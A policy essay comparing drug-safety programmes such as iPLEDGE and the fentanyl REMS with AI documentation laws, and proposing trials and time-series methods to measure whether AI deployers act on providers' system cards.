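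## Rules that oblige people to act on a disclosure

Courts decide after an injury whether a warning was good enough, but regulators can require people to act on a warning beforehand. The FDA, for example, forbids pharmacists to dispense a few dangerous drugs until a doctor has recorded a test result. Governments have started to write rules about AI documentation too, but most American rules only require someone to produce a document.

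### What a REMS adds to a label

In 2007 Congress let the FDA require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme for a drug whose label is not enough to protect patients. The FDA sets the requirements and approves the plan, while the manufacturer designs it, runs it and reports on the results (HHS Office of Inspector General, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, 2020).

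Some programmes are mild, such as the one for long-acting opioids, which consisted mainly of optional training for doctors, paid for by manufacturers. Manufacturers repeatedly missed their targets for the number of doctors trained, and their data were too poor for the FDA to tell whether fewer patients were coming to harm. In 2018 the agency changed the programme's goal from reducing harm to educating prescribers.

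In the strictest drug programmes, doctors, pharmacies and patients have to enrol, and the pharmacy may dispense the drug only if certain conditions are met. A doctor who doubts the warning, or never read it, still has to complete the required steps.

### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin treats severe acne but causes serious birth defects if a woman takes it while pregnant. When the FDA approved it in 1982, doctors received a label and letters about the risk. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) describes how the rules grew stricter each time women continued to become pregnant on the drug.

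| Period | Main safeguard | Evidence on testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2001 | Stronger label, education, consent forms | 36% of women of childbearing age had no pregnancy test before treatment |
| 2001 to 2006 | Doctor puts a yellow sticker on the prescription to show that testing and counselling took place | Over 90% of prescriptions had a sticker, but about 9% of women who got one reported no test |
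| Since 2006 | A national computer system, iPLEDGE, authorises each prescription only after the doctor records a negative test | Pharmacies dispensed 0.6 to 2 prescriptions in 10,000 without authorisation (2017 to 2021) |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing, since an authorisation proves only that the doctor recorded a test. Even so, compliance clearly improved when the pharmacist could no longer dispense without proof. Doctors almost always applied the sticker, but it failed because some had not done what it certified.

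It is much less clear that iPLEDGE reduced pregnancies compared with the sticker programme. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) followed 8,344 women in a Californian health system. Exposed pregnancies fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under the sticker programme to 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be chance. There were only 29 such pregnancies, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly two-thirds to a rise of more than half. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported national pregnancy rates of 0.65% of women in 2006 and 0.33% in 2009, against an estimated 0.29% under the sticker programme. This comparison may be biased against iPLEDGE, because monthly testing probably uncovered pregnancies that would previously have gone unreported.

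The rate has since dropped to about one pregnancy per 1,000 women, according to the FDA, but unplanned pregnancies were also becoming rarer nationwide. Women on isotretinoin become pregnant less often than women on other acne drugs, partly because those who want a baby choose a different drug.

*Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* reports 3.5 to 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in Germany, 3.1 to 6.2 in Canada, 3.3 to 6.5 in the United States and only 0.32 to 0.95 in France. Germany, Canada and France had no national computer check like iPLEDGE. The comparison is rough because the studies counted pregnancies differently and the American one also covers nine years before iPLEDGE, but it gives no sign that the American system did better.

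The most direct evidence of benefit is the number of pregnancies that iPLEDGE detected before treatment began, between 20 and 48 in each reporting period from 2017 to 2021. In the same periods, between 182 and 189 women were reported pregnant, nearly all of them after exposure to the drug. Without the second test, there might have been 10% to 25% more exposed pregnancies. The remaining cases mostly occurred because women did not use two methods of contraception, their contraception failed, or they had planned to abstain and did not, none of which a pharmacy computer can detect.

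### What iPLEDGE costs

About half of isotretinoin patients are men, who faced no risk of pregnancy but still had to enrol and see a doctor each month. Until recently, the doctor also had to log a monthly counselling session for them. The FDA examined a year of refused authorisations for patients who could not become pregnant and found that 72% to 78% were refused because a doctor had not logged the session. Across all patients, the system issued well over a million refusals in each reporting period, though one prescription could account for several.

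Women who could become pregnant had seven days to collect their first prescription. The 15% to 20% who missed that window had to wait 19 days from their last pregnancy test before taking another. Over about five years, the repeat tests found 12 pregnancies. If about 150,000 women who could become pregnant joined in each period, as in the last one, the rule delayed treatment for roughly 10,000 women for every pregnancy found.

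When iPLEDGE moved to a new contractor in December 2021, many users could not log in and patients went without treatment. A company that makes its product available only through a compliance system needs to plan for outages.

In February 2026 the FDA approved a version of iPLEDGE that drops the 19-day wait and the monthly log for patients who can't become pregnant, according to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. Doctors may also let women take pregnancy tests at home once treatment has started. Home testing saves a trip but is somewhat less reliable. In a study of 89 patients who tested at home during the pandemic, about 16% falsified their results.

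### Fast-acting fentanyl

The American programme for fast-acting fentanyl, a kind of drug that Spanish authorities later struggled to restrict, began in March 2012. In both countries, the drug is approved only for cancer patients who are opioid-tolerant, meaning that their bodies have adjusted to daily opioids. It can stop the breathing of people without this tolerance. The programme required doctors and pharmacists to take training and enrol, and patients to sign an agreement that they understood the risks.

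Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, ran an interrupted time series analysis of Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. Prescribing dropped by 26.7% when the programme started. About a year later it began to rise, and it returned almost to its old level even though fewer doctors were prescribing the drug. The rise coincided with the success of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose maker reportedly marketed it aggressively and helped doctors and patients with the programme's paperwork. The manufacturer may therefore have made help with the safeguard part of its sales effort.

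The programme initially reduced prescribing by about 27% both for patients with cancer, who had an approved reason to take the drug, and for patients without it, which is spillover again. It did better at reducing the share of first prescriptions that went to patients with no known tolerance. That share was about 30% before 2012, fell by more than a fifth immediately, and kept falling.

Later figures look worse. *Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) used 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained through a freedom of information request. It found that five years into the programme, between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients on these drugs were not opioid-tolerant, depending on the product. The two studies used different data, and Fleischman's team counted patients as tolerant if they qualified over any one of several periods, which would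 lower the share counted as non-tolerant. Neither study supports the idea that the programme solved the problem.

Doctors who prescribed the drug inappropriately mostly understood the warning but did not act on it. A year into the programme, only 11.6% of surveyed prescribers wrongly believed that they could give the drug to patients without tolerance, yet in a later survey 34.2% reported prescribing it for long-term pain unrelated to cancer. The programme had a plan for dealing with those who broke its rules, but Rollman and colleagues found no report of anyone being removed for inappropriate prescribing.

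The FDA's five-year review concluded that the programme was missing its overall goal and most of its objectives (Medical Xpress, 2019). In 2019 the agency proposed requiring documented proof of tolerance and a patient registry. Before that, the pharmacy could confirm that everyone had enrolled and signed, but had no proof that the patient was suitable. With isotretinoin, somebody had to record a new test result for every prescription, which probably explains much of the gap in compliance between the two programmes.

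### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to requiring deployers to act on what providers write. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to screen job applicants, mark exams or decide whether a person qualifies for a loan.

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures that let people oversee it.

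Article 26 requires the deployer to take steps to use the system as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must tell the provider and stop using it. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

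Under **Article 25** of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

If a bank buys a general assistant for answering emails and its staff start using it to score loan applicants, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system. The bank must then test and document the system and set up risk management, even though it did not build the model. The original provider must normally supply information to help, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Every provider of a general system therefore has a reason to include such a statement, whether or not it knows of any weakness. As a result, the Act may make out-of-scope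 statements more common but less informative.

Article 26 also makes whatever instructions the provider writes legally binding on deployers. If the instructions for a hiring tool require a trained recruiter to review every rejection, each employer that buys it has to arrange that. Vague instructions would weaken the duty, because it would be hard to show that an employer failed to follow an instruction such as "use with appropriate care". Article 26 will therefore have little effect unless regulators enforce Article 13 well.

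None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already regulated for safety, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. No one can measure compliance with Article 26 before the end of 2027.

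The Act's rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to give documentation to companies that build systems on them. Mills reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The documentation duty applies only to providers, so a company that builds an ordinary customer-service assistant doesn't have to read what it receives.

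### American rules

Most American rules require only disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish, with each new model, a report on its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. SB 53 does not require deployers to read any of these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risks.

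The federal rule on model cards for predictive tools in health-record software, which ONC has proposed to drop, had the same gap. Software makers had to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each tool, but the rule did not require hospitals to look at them. From May 2025, however, a civil rights rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the tools they used to support care relied on factors such as race or sex, and to reduce any resulting discrimination. Hospitals that wanted to comply had good reason to read the source attributes, so repealing the disclosure requirement would make that duty harder to meet.

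Federal agencies also deploy AI. In a December 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies that buy large language models to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. The memo implements an order against ideological bias in AI, so it is mostly about whether answers are truthful and neutral. An agency could comply without anyone reading the card. An April 2025 memo requires more. Before agencies use AI for decisions with serious consequences for people, they must test it and assess its likely impact, and they must stop using it if they can't meet the minimum safeguards.

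Colorado's 2024 law required developers to give deployers documentation on high-risk systems, and required deployers to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 passed a narrower replacement, due to start in January 2027. The new law reportedly drops the deployers' impact assessments but keeps the developers' duty to supply documentation, which would move Colorado closer to the Californian approach.

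| Rule | What the author of the document must do | What the deployer must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Supply instructions for use | Follow them, oversee the system, report serious risks | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Supply documentation to companies that build on the model | Nothing under this duty | In force |
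| US health software rule | Show source attributes | Nothing | Repeal proposed |
| Federal purchasing memo | Supply a card and policy to win the contract | Ask for them | In force for federal agencies |
| California SB 53 | Publish reports | Nothing | In force |
| Colorado | Supply documentation | Fewer duties than under the 2024 law | Replacement due January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Nothing specific to the tool's maker | Have the tool audited, publish a summary, notify applicants | In force |

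### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 is the only rule in the table with published figures on what deployers did. City officials began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified job candidates (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Auditors decide for themselves how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

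The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 20% of women to the interview stage, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.5 has complied and may keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

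For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and the required notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools. Others can decide that their tool merely informs the recruiter and publish nothing, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

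The state's audit suggests that the city often couldn't tell whether companies were complying either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team reviewed the same number and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt add, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, that the department did little to look for violations on its own initiative and has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

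The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants to these employers often don't know that software screened them, so they don't think to complain. Employers have so far risked little by publishing nothing, whereas a poor audit may draw attention from journalists and lawyers.

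These results count against a simple version of the earlier prediction that deployers respond more to a legal duty than to a system card. Employers in New York had a legal duty, and few visibly met it. Pharmacists almost always met theirs with isotretinoin, because they needed an authorisation number before they could dispense it. The seller of a hosted hiring tool could do something similar by keeping the tool off for New York jobs until the employer uploads a current audit. Some employers might upload a poor audit, as some patients faked their pregnancy tests, but an employer could no longer skip the audit by deciding privately that the law did not apply to it.

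## Which effects could be measured, and how

Anyone who studies deployers from outside, as the New York investigators did, sees little beyond what the deployers publish. Drug regulators have spent decades working out what to measure after a drug warning, and most of their measures have an AI equivalent, but the data are usually in companies' private records.

### What researchers count after a drug warning

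*Measuring the impact of medicines regulatory interventions* (Goedecke, Morales and colleagues) reviewed 153 studies of what happened after regulators acted on a medicine, for instance by issuing a warning or withdrawing it. Of these, 55% measured how much people used the medicine, 27% measured health outcomes, and 18% measured knowledge, behaviour or clinical practice. Few looked for unintended effects.

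Only one of the 153 studies was a randomised trial, and 52% covered several regulatory actions at once. Of the 42 that measured health outcomes, 27 reported a benefit. Weak methods may explain some of these reported benefits, since 29% of all the studies described their figures without any statistical test. Moriarty and colleagues note that better-designed studies tended to report smaller or mixed effects.

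The AI equivalent of drug use is the number of requests a deployer sends to a model, which providers already count for billing. If deployers mostly keep a model and change what surrounds it, that number will barely change after a disclosure. It could rise if a deployer has a second copy of the model check the first copy's work. Studies of AI documentation should therefore concentrate on changes in practice, which drug researchers have measured least.

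EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024) is a better template than the published studies because it covers every step from receiving a warning to a change in patients' health. It advises companies to consider a first evaluation 12 to 24 months after a safety measure starts and an overall evaluation within four years. AI researchers would have to work much faster, since Anthropic replaced Claude Fable twice between June and November 2026.

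### Seven effects on a deployer

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence of safer use to the strongest.

| Effect on the deployer | Nearest drug measure | Possible data source | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the document | Views of safety material online | Provider's web logs | An open page may go unread, and colleagues share copies |
| Staff recall the risk | Surveys of doctors | Questionnaires | Careful people are likelier to reply |
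| Staff test for the risk on their own material | Share of patients who get a recommended test | Deployer's test records | A team may run a test and ignore the result |
| The deployer adds a safeguard | Fewer prescriptions alongside an interacting drug | Settings on the provider's platform | Checks in the deployer's own code don't appear, and staff may approve everything |
| The deployer narrows the use | Share of patients within the approved use | Stated purposes, compared with requests | The excluded use may move to another provider |
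| The deployer chooses another model | Switches to other treatments | Records from a service that resells many models | Price may be the reason, and the new model may be worse |
| Fewer incidents occur | Rate of the side effect | Incident reports, insurance claims | A warning can lead people to report more |

A provider could start measuring now whether people open its documents. Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Documentation Use Through Log Analysis*, analyzed Google's records of documentation visits by more than 100,000 users of four services in May 2020, including which pages they visited and for how long. They matched these visits to the same accounts' later requests and found that the pages people visited were associated with whether they later used the service. A provider could match visits to its system card with customers' settings in the same way.

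Nam and colleagues could follow only people who had logged in, and their method counts developers who share a corporate account as one person. The time recorded on a page includes any breaks the reader took while it was open. People who already plan to build something read more, so a link between reading and later behaviour doesn't show that reading caused the behaviour.

Questions about recall can give away the answer. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) gives "do you know that product X is contraindicated for disease Y?" as an example to avoid. To test whether a bank's engineer remembers a warning about prompt injection, a researcher should ask what could go wrong when the assistant opens an outside web page, without mentioning prompt injection. Even a good recall score is weak evidence about decisions. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards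 with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), a comparison of documentation formats, measured how quickly people understood each version and which they preferred to consult. By the paper's own account, neither result directly measures whether readers choose better models.

Local testing is the most useful of the middle measures, because deployers would be unlikely to test for the disclosed fault unless they knew about it. Local testing also matters in itself, since Chae and colleagues cite research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and how models did in independent use. Some deployers may soon keep records of such tests. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes that teams in high-stakes fields record the set-up, the scores and the resulting decision after every round of testing, even if they abandon that version. If the records had dates, a researcher could check whether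 tests for a fault began after the provider disclosed it, but teams that volunteered to keep them would probably be more careful than most.

Downloads are a publicly visible measure of model choice, but popularity has little to do with risk information. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) suggested a randomised trial in which researchers would add usage instructions to dataset pages and count downloads, much as Liang's team did with model cards. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), the documentation features that mattered most for popular models were those that help people understand, try, trace or cite a model. The study's measures did not distinguish cards that explain a model's limits from cards that are merely long.

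People care most about incidents, but these are the hardest effect to count. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists several problems with reports of side effects. People report only some of them, a warning can prompt more reports, reports often tail off once a danger is well known, and nobody knows exactly how many patients took the drug. Suppose a hospital's transcription tool invents 100 sentences a month and staff report 5 of them. After reading the provider's card, the hospital cuts the silences from its recordings and tells doctors what to look for. The tool now invents 50 sentences a month and staff report 15, so reports have tripled even though errors have halved.

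### Randomly assigning documents to business customers

A provider could send half of its business customers its usual system card and the other half the same card with a one-page summary of the risks for deployers. Three months later, it would compare how many companies in each half had tested for a fault named in the summary. No customer would receive less information than they do now.

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment on website owners, described in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They found 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without a privacy setting that German authorities require. They randomly varied whether the owner got a letter or an email, who sent it, and whether it described the problem as a privacy problem, a legal problem, or a legal problem that could lead to fines. A control group got no message. Software checked every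 site four times a day.

By the end of the study, 56.6% of the contacted website owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group. About five weeks after the first message, 30% of owners who got a message about privacy had fixed it, compared with 43% of those who got a message about the law and 50% of those whose legal message also mentioned fines. This supports the prediction that deployers respond more to a legal duty than to a plain statement of risk. But the fix was a single setting that the researchers could see from outside, whereas most safeguards against prompt injection are harder to add and invisible to outsiders. Of the owners who complied, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether.

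A fuller explanation may not work better. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), another randomised trial of security notices, 45.3% of recipients fixed the fault when the notice described a possible attack and 52.0% when it did not. Nearly all of the gap came from one type of fault, so the result may not generalise.

The number of deployers a trial needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number in each group is approximately:

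n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of deployers in the two groups that test for the fault. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test that looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power).

Suppose that 40% of deployers test for the fault after reading the ordinary card, and the provider hopes the summary will raise this to 50%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10², or about 385 deployers in each group.

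The effect could be much smaller. If the summary changed testing by 5.83%, the average change in prescriptions after drug advisories, the share would move by just over two percentage points.

| Change the trial must detect | Deployers in each group |
|---|---|
| Testing rises from 40% to 50% | 385 |
| Testing rises from 40% to 45% | 1,530 |
| Testing falls from 40% to 37.7% (a relative change of 5.83%) | 6,850 |
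| Yearly incidents fall from 2% of deployers to 1% | 2,320 |
| Yearly incidents fall from 2% of deployers by 5.83% | 220,000 |

The 40% and 2% figures are invented. Detecting a 5.83% rise in testing would take about 6,990 deployers, slightly more than detecting a fall of the same size. The second row is the more realistic target, even for a good summary. If the summary adds 10 points among deployers who open it but only half do, the gap between the groups shrinks to 5 points and the trial needs four times as many deployers. The last row shows why a trial is unlikely to detect a modest effect on incidents.

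Relying on questionnaires would make the trial even larger. At the one-in-20 response rate of Ajibode's survey, getting 385 answers per group would require inviting 7,700 deployers per group.

The provider has to randomise whole companies, because a bank's lawyer and its engineer could otherwise receive different versions of the documentation and compare them. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* explains that this reduces the sample size, since a product with 500,000 users may have only 5,000 customer organisations. In Microsoft's tests, experiments that randomised organisations could detect only effects at least ten times as large as those detectable by randomising users.

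The figures in the table already count companies, so they don't need to be multiplied by ten. Microsoft's warning about size still applies, because a few customers may serve most end users. A provider should report averages across both companies and users, since the first mainly reflects small customers while the second mainly reflects large ones. Microsoft found that adjusting for customers' behaviour before the experiment helped a good deal, while matching similar organisations in pairs lost more than half the data. A provider could likewise adjust for whether each company had tested the previous model.

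### A time series around a revised risk statement

A provider that won't run a trial could study how deployers respond when it revises a risk statement without changing the model. For example, it could measure the weekly share of deployers whose agents need a person's approval to make payments, and compare the share after the revision with the earlier trend. The control group would need to be customers whose agents can also make payments but use a different model with an unchanged card. If the provider kept its old logs, it could run this study on revisions it has already made.

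The method needs many readings and a clear date, and AI rarely provides either. If a provider replaces its model about every eleven weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable, a revision halfway through that period leaves five or six weekly readings on each side. Morrow's team required that no other relevant event occur within six months of a drug advisory, and hardly any system card revision would meet that rule.

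Even in medicine, the date from which to measure a disclosure's effect can be unclear. *Effectiveness of risk minimization measures for the use of cilostazol* reports that use of the drug, which treats poor circulation in the legs, began falling in some countries while regulators were still reviewing it. In AI, security researchers often publish a fault before the provider's document mentions it, so some deployers would change their settings before the official disclosure date.

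### Deployers with and without a duty

Researchers could also use the staggered start of the EU's AI Act to compare deployers who must follow the provider's instructions with deployers who don't yet have to. The Act's duties start in December 2027 for deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and eight months later for deployers of AI built into safety-regulated products.

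Those two groups use very different products. A closer comparison would follow one hiring tool that employers use both inside and outside the EU. Researchers would record the share of employers in each place that had named someone to oversee the tool, before and after the start date, and compare the changes. If the share rose from 30% to 60% in the EU and from 30% to 40% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points.

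That estimate would probably be too low. Many companies will act before the deadline, and some prepared for the original date of August 2026. The seller may also add an oversight feature for every customer at once. On the other hand, some employers may name an overseer on paper and change nothing else, so researchers should also check whether overseers ever reject the tool's recommendations. A study that starts now would have only a year of data from before the deadline.

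A provider could create a cleaner comparison with a rule of its own, requiring customers to answer three questions about a risk before their agents can spend money. It could apply the rule to customers in random order over several months, using those still waiting as the control group.

### Model updates and news

A new card usually arrives with a new model, which may affect deployers' behavior more than the card does. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that an updated model can fail on inputs its predecessor handled correctly, which makes people who rely on it perform worse. Researchers should therefore record the exact model version with every outcome and, where possible, keep participants on one version until the study ends.

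In a randomised trial, an update affects both groups alike. Suppose the share of deployers with incidents falls from 2.0% to 1.5% in the group given the ordinary card and to 1.3% in the group given the summary. The update, or something else that affected everyone, accounts for the 0.5-point fall common to both groups, and the summary accounts for at most 0.2 points. In a time series without a control group, the whole 0.7-point fall would look like an effect of the summary.

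News is harder to deal with, even in a trial. If a bank loses money to a prompt-injection attack in the week a provider sends out its summary, the control group may learn everything in the summary from the news, and the trial will find no difference. The provider could then conclude only that the summary added nothing to that week's news coverage. Repeating the trial with a less publicized fault would test the summary more fairly.

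### What providers would have to release

For a randomised trial with one main outcome, a provider could publish as few as four numbers: how many deployers were in each group, and how many in each group tested for the fault. Outsiders could then check the result themselves. To look further, they would need a table with one row per deployer, giving:

- which document it received, and when anyone there first opened it
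- the model version it used each month
- which of the provider's safeguards it had switched on
- its size and industry, in broad bands

Google protected its users by replacing account names with random codes, using monthly totals, and adding a little random noise. These steps work less well for deployers, because anyone in the industry could recognise a bank that sends a third of a provider's traffic. For the largest customers, an outside researcher could write the analysis, and the provider could run it and release only the totals.

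Providers should also publish their plans before they see the results. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* found that 18 American drug safety programmes each had between 10 and 57 measures of success. With 57 independent measures and a 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance. The plan for Morrow's study is public in an EU register, under Therapeutics Initiative's *Influence of safety advisories on drug utilization*. Readers can see that it proposed about 30 advisories from each of five countries, while the published paper covered 24 advisories from four countries.

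A provider has a legal reason to avoid such studies, since proof that most customers never opened its warnings could help a plaintiff. Drug companies in Europe have less choice, because the EMA expects them to include the results of any such evaluation in their regular safety reports.
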